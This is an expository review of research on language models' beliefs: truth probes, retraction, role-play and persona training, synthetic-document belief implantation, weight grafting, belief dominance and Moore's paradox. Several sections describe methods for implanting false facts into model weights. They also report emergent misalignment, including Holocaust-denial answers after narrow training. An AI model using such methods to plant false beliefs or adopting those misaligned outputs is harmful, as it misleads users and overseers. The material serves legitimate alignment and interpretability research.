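Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, gave ten open-weight models a simple selection task. Candidate B had a score of 9, the others had 7 and 5, and B also had priority. The models chose B. The experimenters then withdrew the statement about priority and asked again. B was still the right choice because it had the highest score, but on average the models chose it only 46.7 percent of the time. When B's score was not the highest, so that the answer should change, they were right 93.1 percent of the time. A short written explanation before the answer raised the 46.7 percent figure to 74.5 percent, while telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped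 much less.

These models dropped the conclusion along with one of its supports, even though another support remained. De Kleer's labels prevent this mistake, because a claim that loses one derivation can still be supported by another. The models have up to 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better. Tests of discharge should also include cases where the conclusion should survive, because a model that abandons everything connected with the premise would pass a test that only included cases where the conclusion should disappear.

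Other models keep using an interpretation after later words have ruled it out. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested this with sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted, and has to give this up at "ran". In the models Ding tested, the abandoned reading still influenced how they analysed later sentences, about three quarters as much as a sentence in which the deer really is the object. People show a similar influence. In a transformer, it can be traced to the activations for "the deer", which the model computes before it reaches "ran" and still uses when it processes later tokens. When Ding replaced those activations in two large models, almost all of the effect disappeared.

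Ding also tested plain statements that a later sentence corrects. The old value still influenced later predictions in eight of nine models, and in most of them the influence came through tokens after the original statement. *Lost with a Map* (2026) likewise found that an outdated value could influence a model several turns after the update. A transformer therefore cannot discharge a premise just by giving less weight to the words that introduced it if later tokens already carry information from it.

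Withdrawing or correcting a statement isn't quite the same as discharging a supposition, because the text first presented the statement as fact. Models do go through something like the full procedure of supposing and discharging when they reason in writing. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a scheme for labelling the steps in models' written reasoning, has a category for assumptions, modelled on those that a proof discharges. A model that writes "assume n is even" and later "so if n is even, n² is even" has left a record of the premise that it can consult. The written steps don't show whether the model's activations treat the premise as discharged after that.

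Isolation is the least studied operation. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes one way it can fail. When a problem gave no prices and the question began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", a model calculated a total of $42 without comment. That is reasonable, since "given that" invites the reader to accept what follows. But in questions about a text, models sometimes attributed the invented premise to the passage. The planner would make the same mistake if it answered a what-if question correctly and then told the next driver that the closure was in the traffic report. An experimenter would have to give the model a task after the hypothetical question is over to test for the more serious failure, in which the planner actually sends the van through the tunnel because of the supposed closure.

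## Role-play, conversation and training: when asserted content becomes believed

When a dispatcher asks a what-if question, the closure is clearly hypothetical. Language models also make false statements in their own voice, because a user has asked them to play a character or because a long conversation has led them to. Suppose an engineer tells the route planner to act as the planner of a city whose bridge collapsed last year. The planner will tell every driver that the bridge is closed. The engineer will want to know whether the planner's real map still includes the bridge, and whether it still will tomorrow.

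A conversation changes only a language model's activations, which do not carry over to the next conversation, while training changes the weights used in every later conversation.

### Conversations that reverse a truth direction

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a truth direction through whole conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. To fit the direction, they used yes-or-no questions with settled answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" The model processed each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and they recorded the residual stream at that answer. A linear probe then learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. They summarised how well the direction separated the two with a margin,

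margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)],

where the sum is over the questions q and φ is the probe's score. If the right answer to a question scores 2 and the wrong one −1, that question adds 3. A negative margin means that the direction ranks wrong answers above right ones.

The first version of the direction failed a simple control. The experimenters told the model it was opposite day and gave it two reversed answers as examples, including that the Earth is larger than the sun. The model then answered only 11.8 percent of general factual questions correctly, and the margin became negative. The direction had apparently tracked the answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, so that it had to rely on something that stays the same when the instructions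 reverse the expected answers.

They then gave Gemma two ready-made conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Even the stricter direction reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", while the margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The model's answers showed the same pattern. Its accuracy fell only from 99 to 95 percent on general questions, but from 77.8 percent to zero on chakras. It fell from 86.4 to 36.4 percent on consciousness, where the researchers counted denials of experience as correct. The direction also reversed when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma changed somewhat less, and a 4-billion-parameter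 version hardly changed at all.

If the direction marked belief, Gemma would have changed its beliefs about chakras within a few exchanges. Another experiment makes this unlikely. When Gemma processed a debate between two copies of a language model about whether they are conscious, the direction switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. People don't change their beliefs each time they change sides in a practice debate. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes reflect the role the model is playing and not a deeper change in what it knows.

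Text framed as fiction had a much weaker effect. The margin hardly moved after the model supplied a story the user had requested about a civilisation inside the sun. A story in which a language model, also named Gemma, becomes conscious moved it more, but still much less than the conversations did. The explicit fictional frame seems to isolate the content. A simpler possible explanation is that a question asked after a story is usually about the real world, while a question asked during a conversation continues it. The model may be selecting a context to answer from, as the router does with Anna's cup.

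Lampinen and colleagues extended the chakra conversation with one exchange in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. This only partly reversed the role's effect, as the margin moved back towards the correct answers but did not become positive again. The margin for general questions shrank, which the researchers had not expected.

These results support the worry that a truth direction marks only what holds in the current context. They don't show that the model uses this direction, since the experimenters read it only after the answer was in the text. For a causal test, the experimenters fitted a different direction at the token before the answer. Pushing activations along it made Gemma answer "yes" more often when there was no earlier conversation. The same push had this effect after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation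 it made Gemma answer "no" more often.

### Why a historical character can leave the direction alone

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* seems to find the opposite. It had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Athenian chronicler. For each character, the experimenters compared false statements that people of the time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with statements on the same topics that people of the time already knew to be false.

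A system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, was enough to make Llama answer every question about its identity in character. The experimenters also tried giving the model up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life without naming the character. With all 32, about half of its answers were in character.

Both methods lowered the truth probe's scores for every kind of statement, including plain truths. Scores for false beliefs from the character's era fell least, so those beliefs gained relative to other falsehoods. With the system prompt, this happened for all 15 characters. On Llama, facts from other characters' lives produced about three quarters of the gain, so part of it came from historical material in general. But the era's beliefs still scored close to the other falsehoods, and when Llama spoke as Darwin, the probe placed the aether among the false statements.

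The two studies used different models, but that explains little. Lampinen and colleagues found larger changes in larger models, and Llama is larger than Gemma. More directly, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that prompts can also reverse a truth probe's classifications on the same Llama model. Each system prompt argued as convincingly as possible for one false claim, and ordinary truth probes then classified most of these claims as true and the correct alternatives as false.

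The choice of questions probably matters more. A Darwin prompt gives the character's era, way of speaking and limits of knowledge, but doesn't discuss the aether. The conversations with Gemma and the prompts that Slocum and colleagues wrote contained arguments for the claims that the experimenters then tested. Statements about the aether are closer to the general questions that stayed stable in Gemma. They also concern settled science, whereas Gemma was less reliable about consciousness and chakras even before the conversations.

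The studies also read the activations in different places. Lampinen and colleagues read them at the model's own "Yes" or "No", where they would plausibly reflect whether that answer suits the conversation. The role-play study read them at the end of a bare statement in the user's turn, where the character isn't speaking. Placing the statements in the model's turn made little difference, so who is speaking can't be the whole explanation. The difference between a statement and an answer to a question may still matter. To find out which factor matters most, an experimenter could use one model and one set of claims, vary whether the conversation includes arguments for them, and read the activations at both a bare statement and an answer.

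### Familiar fictions and unfamiliar names

The contrast between stories and conversations suggests that a model is less affected by content it can recognise as fiction. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, provide related evidence from 21 open-weight models. They gave each model a list of 100 statements that are neither true nor false of the real world, then asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. Some lists contained statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", while others used names the researchers had invented, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

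The researchers took the true statements that each model normally accepts and counted how many it stopped accepting after the list. For city locations, the median across models was 27 percent after a list from fiction and 51 or 53 percent after a list with invented names, depending on how the researchers had built the names. For word definitions, it was 34 percent after fiction and 49 or 67 percent after invented names. The models most often gave up statements about rare or ambiguous things, such as the statement that Lima is in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio.

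The study measured only the loss of true beliefs, so it doesn't show that the models came to believe in Norminsk. A model that has just read 100 statements with no truth value may be more likely to answer "neither". That alone wouldn't explain why invented names caused a greater loss of true beliefs than Bikini Bottom did. A model that recognises Bikini Bottom may attribute the sentence to a cartoon and keep its beliefs about real geography, while nothing in the text indicates what Norminsk belongs to.

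Dies and colleagues also ran a version with probes. They retrained the probes with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true, and fewer than 8 percent of true statements changed classification. But the model never read the fictional or invented statements as a list before the test statement, so we can infer little from the small effect about how a misleading context changes a model's activations.

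### Training a character into the weights

A persona prompt works only while it is in the model's context. The role-play study also used two methods that change the model's weights. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character. Character training was a longer procedure that started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. The model learned to prefer answers that fit this description over its own out-of-character answers, and then trained on passages in which the character reflects on itself.

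For comparison, the experimenters produced *emergent misalignment*, broad misbehaviour after narrow training. They trained a model to give bad medical advice, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions too. Llama gave harmful answers 6 percent of the time on a set of open-ended questions, up from none.

Two behavioural tests accompanied the probes. In one, the experimenters wrote a false claim into the model's side of the conversation, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded how often the model defended the claim. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and recorded how often the model used the claim in its reasoning. Probe scores are scaled so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The lift is the rise in score after training.

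| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | False statements tested | Probe lift | Defended | Used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | Beliefs of the character's era | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | Beliefs of the character's era | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | Mostly harmful claims | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The lifts are not strictly comparable. The +0.28 figure covers only claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them, while the behavioural rates next to it cover 13 kinds of statement. The +0.124 figure appears to be how much more the era's beliefs rose in an earlier layer than other falsehoods on the same topics. In a later layer, character training scored +0.201 on that relative measure and persona fine-tuning scored −0.029. Character training therefore clearly moved the representations more than persona fine-tuning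 did, but the table can't show exactly how far it fell short of emergent misalignment.

The persona fine-tuned model is the clearest case of a model asserting claims it doesn't believe. It answered nearly every identity question in character, and 64.9 percent of the time it defended truths that the character's era accepted. But when challenged on the era's mistakes, it usually gave them up, often while still speaking as the character. The probe helped predict which claims the model would keep. The model defended about 7 percent of statements with probe scores one standard deviation below average and 27 percent of those with scores one standard deviation above.

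Character training is harder to interpret. The trained model defended Victorian mistakes about as often as the misaligned model defended harmful falsehoods, although its representations had apparently changed less. It was also much more likely than the original model to deny modern facts that the character could not have accepted. However, the experimenters kept the persona prompt in place during these tests, so the model may have stood by its claims because it was playing a stubborn character. Testing it without the prompt would help show whether it believes the claims or is only playing the role.

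The misaligned model had no character to play, so its results are better evidence that training can change what a model takes to be true. It defended only 35 percent of ordinary truths, so the results don't just reflect a general tendency to stand by its answers. But many of the statements express values as well as facts, such as "Torture is a legitimate and effective method for extracting critical intelligence", and a higher probe score for these could reflect approval instead of belief. Approval is a less plausible explanation for the claim that Auschwitz was only a labour camp, and Holocaust denials like this were among the statements whose scores rose most.

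### Implanting a single fact

Slocum and colleagues tested belief more directly, by training a model on one specific falsehood at a time. Their main example is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, has four steps:

1. Write a description of a world in which the claim is true, with background, reasons and consequences.
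2. Have a language model plan and write about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and then revise them.
3. Mix these with an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. Train the model to predict all this text, as in its original training.

They use *belief depth* to mean how closely the result resembles ordinary knowledge, and they measure it in three ways. **Generality** is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. They asked for smart-oven code, bakery safety rules, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. **Robustness** is whether the model maintains the claim under scrutiny. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had another model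 argue against the claim for four turns. The third measure is whether the model's **internal representation** of the claim resembles that of a true statement.

They implanted 24 claims and compared document training with system prompts and with a method that edits individual associations in the weights. The edits performed poorly on all three measures. Prompts did well on generality and usually led an ordinary truth probe to classify the claims as true, but the model often abandoned the claims when challenged. Document training succeeded on all three measures for most kinds of claim. Extra reasoning didn't help the model correct the false claims either. A reasoning model trained on the cake claim mentioned in its written reasoning that 350°F was common advice, but still settled on 450°F.

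Another comparison comes close to separating belief from supposition. Slocum and colleagues compared a model trained on a false claim with one that was only told to pretend the claim was true. The two answered direct questions about the claim in much the same way, but the pretending model was poor at maintaining it when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. A supposition should behave like this, since a reasoner can drop it on request. The trained model mostly kept the claim because it was not relying on an instruction to pretend.

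Robustness is an imperfect sign of belief, because a believer should also respond to good evidence. In the debates, the opposing model pointed out real contradictions, and the trained models often responded by arguing against its view with invented details from their training documents. They treated the question as settled and lacked an effective trigger for reopening it. People can be reluctant to revise a belief and still hold it, so this resistance counts more against the models' rationality than against their having beliefs.

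### Which claims stay brittle

The method worked least well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. The researchers sorted their claims into four groups by plausibility:

- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group;
- false but believable earlier events;
- subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane;
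- "egregious" errors, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

The probability the model gave to a claim before training predicted well how successfully training instilled the claim, while the model's own rating of the claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor. The model trained on the gravity claim used the wrong law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This combination is odd for a belief and looks more like having two incompatible answers available, with the task determining which one is used. Unlike Wimmer's Numan, who kept a belief she couldn't reason from, the model reasons from a claim that it rejects when asked to assess it. This is closer to accepting the claim for the task at hand.

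Ordinary probes can miss such differences, so Slocum and colleagues designed a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to find any direction that separated false statements from true ones, implanted or not. They tested each probe on a claim left out of its training. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but failed on all the claims about events after the training data and on three of the five about earlier events. In this test, the probes did not distinguish those claims from real knowledge.

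The researchers found that one of these probes relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. The model may therefore represent some implanted claims partly the way it represents hypotheticals, even though it asserts them as facts. But the probe also used features for how normal a text seems, and the training documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. The probe may have detected that style, which would not show that the model disbelieves the claims.

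Unlike ordinary beliefs, the implanted claims also came up where they didn't belong when models had the plain version of the training. One model, asked about careers in health policy, mentioned a particular drug for ALS. To reduce this, the researchers added the ordinary web pages and put a meaningless tag at the start of every synthetic document. The tag was in the model's input during training, but the model didn't learn to produce it. Together these measures made the claim less intrusive without much loss of depth.

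### Moving a belief from one checkpoint to another

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found a further side effect and a way to reduce it. Companies first train a model to predict text and then train it further to be an assistant, a stage called post-training. Researchers usually implant claims in the finished assistant. Nutter and colleagues instead trained on the synthetic documents at an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from before post-training. They recorded the resulting change in the weights, Δ, and added it to the finished model. If θ stands for a model's weights, then

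θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base).

They expected this to work because the right-hand side is the early model, plus the implanted claim, plus the change that post-training had already made. They call this *grafting*. In one test, they implanted five false claims in Qwen3-14B.

| Version of the model | Belief in the false claims | General ability | Separation of real from made-up things |
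|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 |
| Trained as a finished assistant | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 |

All scores are out of 100. Grafting implanted the claims a little less strongly than direct training but caused much less damage. Weaker implanting doesn't fully explain this. The researchers also stopped direct training early, when belief in the claims had reached 84.2, but by then ability had already fallen to 66.3 and the separation to 60.3.

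The last column measures what they call *reality drift*. Synthetic documents often describe invented companies and people, and a model trained on them also becomes more likely to call other invented things real. The researchers measured this with questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?", comparing the probabilities of the two answers. In a related experiment, the documents described an AI model with an unusual trait, such as a strong concern for animals. The original Qwen model gave Harry Potter a 1 percent chance of being real. This rose to 55 percent after direct training on such documents and to 25 percent after grafting.

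The training seems to have blurred the distinction between fact and fiction instead of adding many separate false beliefs, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model half believed in Harry Potter. In the same experiment, truth probes also became worse at separating real things from made-up ones, mainly because the scores of real things fell. The scores of made-up things rose only from 45 to 50 percent. The training may also have made the model more inclined to answer "real". Reality drift almost disappeared when the researchers added the documents before post-training and then did their own post-training, which suggests that it comes mostly from training a finished assistant.

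The transferred weight change produced the belief in a model that had never trained on the documents after becoming an assistant, so the stored information doesn't depend on the details of post-training. Emergent misalignment was harder to transfer. At normal strength the grafted model showed almost none, and the misbehaviour returned only when the change was two and a half to three times as large. The reason may be that misalignment depends more on the assistant's character than a factual claim does. It may also be the format of the data, because the bad advice came as conversations instead of documents, and Nutter and colleagues saw the same mismatch with other conversational data.

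### Understanding a claim without accepting it

In all these training experiments, the documents presented the claim as fact. A system that learns from text also has to handle novels, satire and reports of other people's mistakes. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued in the early 1990s that people have trouble at first separating such content from what they believe. On his hypothesis, which he traced to Spinoza, people accept a claim in the act of understanding it, and rejecting it takes a separate effort. Descartes had held that people understand a claim first and then decide whether to accept it.

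In one of Gilbert's experiments, people read invented definitions of foreign words and then learned whether each was true or false. Those interrupted by a distracting task at that point later remembered more of the false definitions as true, but not more of the true ones as false. In another experiment, people read crime reports in which false details were printed in red. Distracted readers recommended much longer prison sentences when the false details made the crime sound worse. Uri Hasson and colleagues later found that the effect could disappear for statements that are informative when false, so acceptance may not be automatic for every kind of claim.

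Something similar happens on a small scale in the early layers that Poulis and colleagues probed, where the model seemed to evaluate a sentence's content before processing the "not". The resemblance is only partial, because nothing suggests that the early layers accept the content in the sense of making the model ready to act on it. With a whole text, the story about a civilisation in the sun, Gemma's truth direction stayed almost unchanged, which fits Descartes's order better than Spinoza's.

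Training on fiction doesn't necessarily make a model believe it either. Qwen's original training data almost certainly included a lot of text about Harry Potter, yet the model gave him only a 1 percent chance of being real. It presumably learned that he is fictional from the many texts that mention it. A model trained on thousands of documents that present an invented company as real has no such information about the company.

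Weaker signs that a text is unreliable seem to make little difference. Slocum and colleagues started with crude documents, some of which contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had a language model improve them in different ways. Making the documents more realistic helped much less than making them more consistent and more explicit about the claim. Replacing the people and institutions in the finished documents with famous ones, fictional ones or none had no clear effect. These results conflict somewhat with earlier work by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues, which suggested that models learn to give more weight to sources that look reliable.

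Results with the meaningless tag suggest that an explicit label does not fully confine a claim to the texts that carry it. Models trained on tagged documents still asserted the claim when the tag was absent. In the experiments by Nutter and colleagues, the tag did reduce reality drift. After direct training, it cut the average probability that made-up things were real from 58.8 to 27.7 percent. It also weakened the trait that the documents were meant to instil, but to a lesser extent.

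A meaningless tag differs from a warning that the text is false. One could test the effect of such a warning directly by training copies of one model on the same documents, with the warning before the claim in one set and after it in the other. If Gilbert's hypothesis applies to models, the later warning should work less well. The architecture gives some reason to expect the same result, since a warning at the end cannot change the activations the model has already computed for the claim.

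## Whether belief-like states guide answers, actions and self-reports

If the route planner believes that the bridge is closed, the closure should affect where it sends the vans, and the planner should be able to tell a driver what it believes. Claims that researchers implanted through training partly met the first condition, because models used them in tasks that didn't mention them. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, looked for both abilities in ordinary question answering, using Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and a small Qwen model.

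### Measuring which answer dominates

The experimenters asked questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and usually added a false suggestion, such as New York. The model reasoned in writing and then gave a final answer. To measure how strongly each city was present in the activations along the way, they used Patchscopes, a method in which a model puts its own activations into words. They took the activation at one token and layer, inserted it in place of the "x" in a separate text that began "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. They repeated this with the activation inserted at several layers. The activation scored 1 for Paris if any continuation mentioned Paris, and 0 otherwise.

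The *belief dominance* of an answer b over a stretch of reasoning g is the average of these scores,

BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) · Σ ψ(h, b),

where ψ(h, b) is the score of activation h for b, |g| is the number of tokens and L the number of layers. With 50 tokens and 20 layers there are 1,000 activations. If 600 of them yield "Paris" and 150 yield "New York", the two scores are 0.60 and 0.15, and Paris leads by 0.45. In the main analysis, the experimenters used only the quarter of the layers with the clearest signal and left out tokens that yielded neither answer.

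The table shows the median lead of the true answer over the false one, for questions that the model could answer correctly without help.

| What the prompt added to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention, such as "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, from Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
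| The false answer, and an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false answer, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Mentioning New York had a much smaller effect than calling it the capital, and a reliable source had a larger effect than an unreliable one. Results were similar but weaker on a second task, in which the model had to work out what a pronoun referred to, as in "The bee landed on the flower because it wanted pollen."

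Dominance also predicted the final answer in 90 percent of cases, while counting how often each answer appeared in the written reasoning predicted it in 73 percent. In 64 percent of the cases where a model rejected the false suggestion, the false answer had still been strongly present during its reasoning.

To test whether dominance affects the answer, the experimenters took an activation that encoded the answer the model hadn't chosen and added it at every tenth token of the reasoning. In Llama and Gemma, this moved the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer they were promoting. Chance alone would do so about half the time. When they added the activation at slightly greater strength, the final answer changed in 28 percent of cases, compared with 4.6 percent for random noise and 6.5 percent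 for an unrelated activation. The answer still changed in 19 percent of cases when the experimenters forced the model to write the same reasoning as before, so the effect does not depend on changes in the text. These representations influence what the model answers, though usually not enough to reverse it.

### Would a supposition pass the same test?

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation of a concept that forms in response to the input and guides the model's response. They explicitly do not require the model to hold it to be true, because it is hard to separate what is true from what a model represents as true. This definition requires less than Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion, under which a representation must play a role appropriate for a belief.

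Supposed content would very probably pass these tests. If a user wrote "Suppose the capital of France were New York" and asked where the French president would live, the model would reason about New York. Patchscopes would find New York in the activations, and adding an activation for Paris would push the answer back towards Paris.

Two of the study's conditions come close to this. In one, the model was instructed to treat the user as authoritative regardless of its own knowledge, which is much like being asked to suppose that the user is right. This instruction made the false answer more dominant than a citation of Britannica did. In the other, part of the pronoun task, the model was instructed to choose the reading that made no sense to it. Dominance shifted towards that reading, although the model could follow the instruction only by judging the reading implausible.

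The measure also detects concepts rather than propositions. An activation that yields "Paris" might encode that Paris is the capital, that it isn't, or only that the city is relevant. Chalmers made the same criticism of interpretability research in general. Only 0.23 percent of the continuations were outright negations, but most described the city without indicating whether it was the answer. Belief dominance is therefore best understood as a measure of which competing answer has the most control over the response. A believed answer would usually dominate, but so would one that the model had accepted for the sake of the task.

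### The consciousness indicator HOT-3

The study aimed to test HOT-3, an item from a list of possible signs of consciousness in AI systems that philosophers and scientists drew up from theories in neuroscience. HOT stands for "higher-order theory", the view that a mental state is conscious only if the system also monitors or represents that state. HOT-3 requires an agent whose actions depend on a general system for forming beliefs and choosing what to do. The agent must also be strongly disposed to revise its beliefs in response to *metacognitive monitoring*, or monitoring of its own mental processes.

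The theory behind this item is mainly about perception. Activity in a perceptual system can come from the outside world, imagination or random noise. According to the theory, a monitoring mechanism picks out the reliable signals, and the rest of the system then tends to believe and act on them.

To test monitoring, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked whether models could predict their own belief dominance. They gave a model 30 questions, each labeled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant one of the answers had been when the same model worked on that question. They told the model only that the labels measured the "activation of your brain", then had it label new questions. On the factual questions, Gemma and Llama chose the correct label 42 to 54 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. On the pronoun task, Llama scored barely above chance.

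A model might do this using only cues in the question, such as a citation of Britannica, which tends to go with high numbers. Two further results suggest that the models use more than such cues. On questions where the two models' dominance scores differed, each model predicted its own scores better than the other's. When the experimenters inserted an activation for the false answer while Gemma processed a question, the share of "high" labels for that answer rose from 17 to 47 percent, although the text was the same. Inserting an unrelated activation had little effect.

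As Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues point out, this still doesn't require a separate monitoring process. The inserted activation changes what the model is processing, so the model may respond as it would to a text that emphasized New York more. Similarly, people who are asked whether they believe it's raining usually look out of the window instead of examining their own minds. Answering this way can produce accurate reports about one's beliefs, which is all the planner needs to inform a driver. It isn't enough for a higher-order theory, which requires the system to represent the belief itself.

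The experimenters also measured conflict, which is high when both answers are strongly present to about the same degree. When told to defer to the user, Llama adopted the false answer in 39 percent of low-conflict cases and 53 percent of high-conflict ones. When told to trust its own knowledge, it did so in 11 percent of low-conflict cases and 7 percent of high-conflict ones. Llama therefore followed both instructions more closely when conflict was high, as we would expect if it detected the conflict. However, some questions may lead the model to give more weight to both the instruction and the two answers, which would produce the same pattern.

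Even a clear positive result would not show that a model is conscious, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues don't claim that it would. The theory also requires, among other things, a mechanism that separates reliable perceptions from noise. The theory may be wrong, and so may the assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) therefore treats such indicators as evidence that should raise or lower our credence that a system is conscious.

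HOT-3 comes from a theory about how a system separates what is real from what it imagines, but belief dominance can be high whether the system takes something to be real or only imagines it. The result therefore provides little evidence for the kind of belief the theory is about, and should change our credence in machine consciousness only slightly.

### Do models connect assertion with belief?

The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it often rains without a given person believing it. Yet nobody can sensibly assert it. This puzzle is called Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who drew attention to it. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half of the sentence conflicts with asserting the first. People can suppose that the sentence is true without this conflict,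 as Swanson's umbrella example showed.

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models understand the connection between assertion and belief. They used Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and K2 families, each with and without written reasoning. They added three endings to 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed": "but I don't believe that", the harmless "but that's okay", and the contradictory "but it isn't". They then asked the models whether it made sense for a speaker called Robin to say each sentence.

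All the models except Haiku with reasoning ranked the sentences as people do, accepting the harmless sentences most often, the contradictions least often and Moore's sentences in between. Rewording Moore's sentences generally didn't make them more acceptable, but changing the situation did. In one version, a teacher asks Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment, and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Acceptance of Moore's sentences rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with only 6 and 15 points for the harmless sentences. The models apparently treat reading a sentence aloud as not committing the reader to it.

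They could have worked this out by thinking about what Robin would say, or recalled it from the many texts that discuss the paradox. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues used a standard model of communication, the Rational Speech Act framework. In it, a listener who hears the sentence u works out the speaker's situation s by the rule

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S(u | s).

Here P(s) is how likely the situation was beforehand, and S(u | s) is how likely a speaker in that situation is to say u. If Robin would never say a sentence in some situation, a listener who hears her say it should rule that situation out. Each model rated what Robin would say in 12 situations. Separately, it rated which situation she was in, given what she said.

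In one situation, Robin has good engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but doesn't believe it. Most models judged that she would say "The skywalk isn't safe", and never "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it". They seemed to assume that people assert what they believe, even against their evidence. But when asked who might say the second sentence, many of the same models included Robin. The models accepted more of the situations they should have ruled out when reasoning was switched on, 27 to 58 percent depending on the model family. The Qwen models and Haiku also mentioned Moore in more than 89 percent of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about certain sentences.

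The mismatch supports this conclusion but doesn't settle it. People might show the same mismatch, since listeners look for a charitable explanation of a strange sentence and the skywalk is a good one. Larger models might also do better. More importantly, every question was about Robin, and a model can know that assertion expresses belief and still assert things it doesn't believe, as the persona-trained Llama apparently did.

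### Attributing beliefs and having them

Tracking what someone else believes is a different skill from having beliefs. A planner could record that the driver of van 3 thinks the bridge is open while its own map marks the bridge as closed. A simple database could store the same record without believing anything. Conversely, an animal might have beliefs without being able to attribute beliefs to others.

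*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025) tested the first skill in 24 models using KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions across 13 tasks. The newer models, from GPT-4o onwards, told true factual statements from false ones about 91 percent of the time. In one task, a user says "I believe that p" and asks "Do I believe that p?" The right answer is always yes. GPT-4o got 98.2 percent right when p was true but 64.4 percent when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent.

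The newer models were right 95 percent of the time when the false belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that p", but 62.6 percent of the time when it was the user's own. They can therefore distinguish a false belief from the facts, as the experiments on Anna's cup suggest, but something about the user's own statement makes them less accurate.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, traced the problem to models fact-checking the user's claim. They put the same kind of question to ten open-weight models in 18 different phrasings. Accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones when the user said "I vaguely remember", and 28 points higher with "I believe". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. We would expect this pattern if models answer according to their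 own verdict on the claim, because that verdict conflicts with the user's attitude when the user doubts something true.

The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. On false claims, models that checked the facts were right 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for those that did not. For phrasings such as "I believe" and "I think", telling models not to check raised average accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 percent, while telling them to check lowered it to 37.2 percent. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can do the task but confuse it with another one.

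They also reduced the models' attention to the claim during answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59 to 71 percent, and the model remained almost as good at judging whether the claims were false. None of the other nine models improved significantly.

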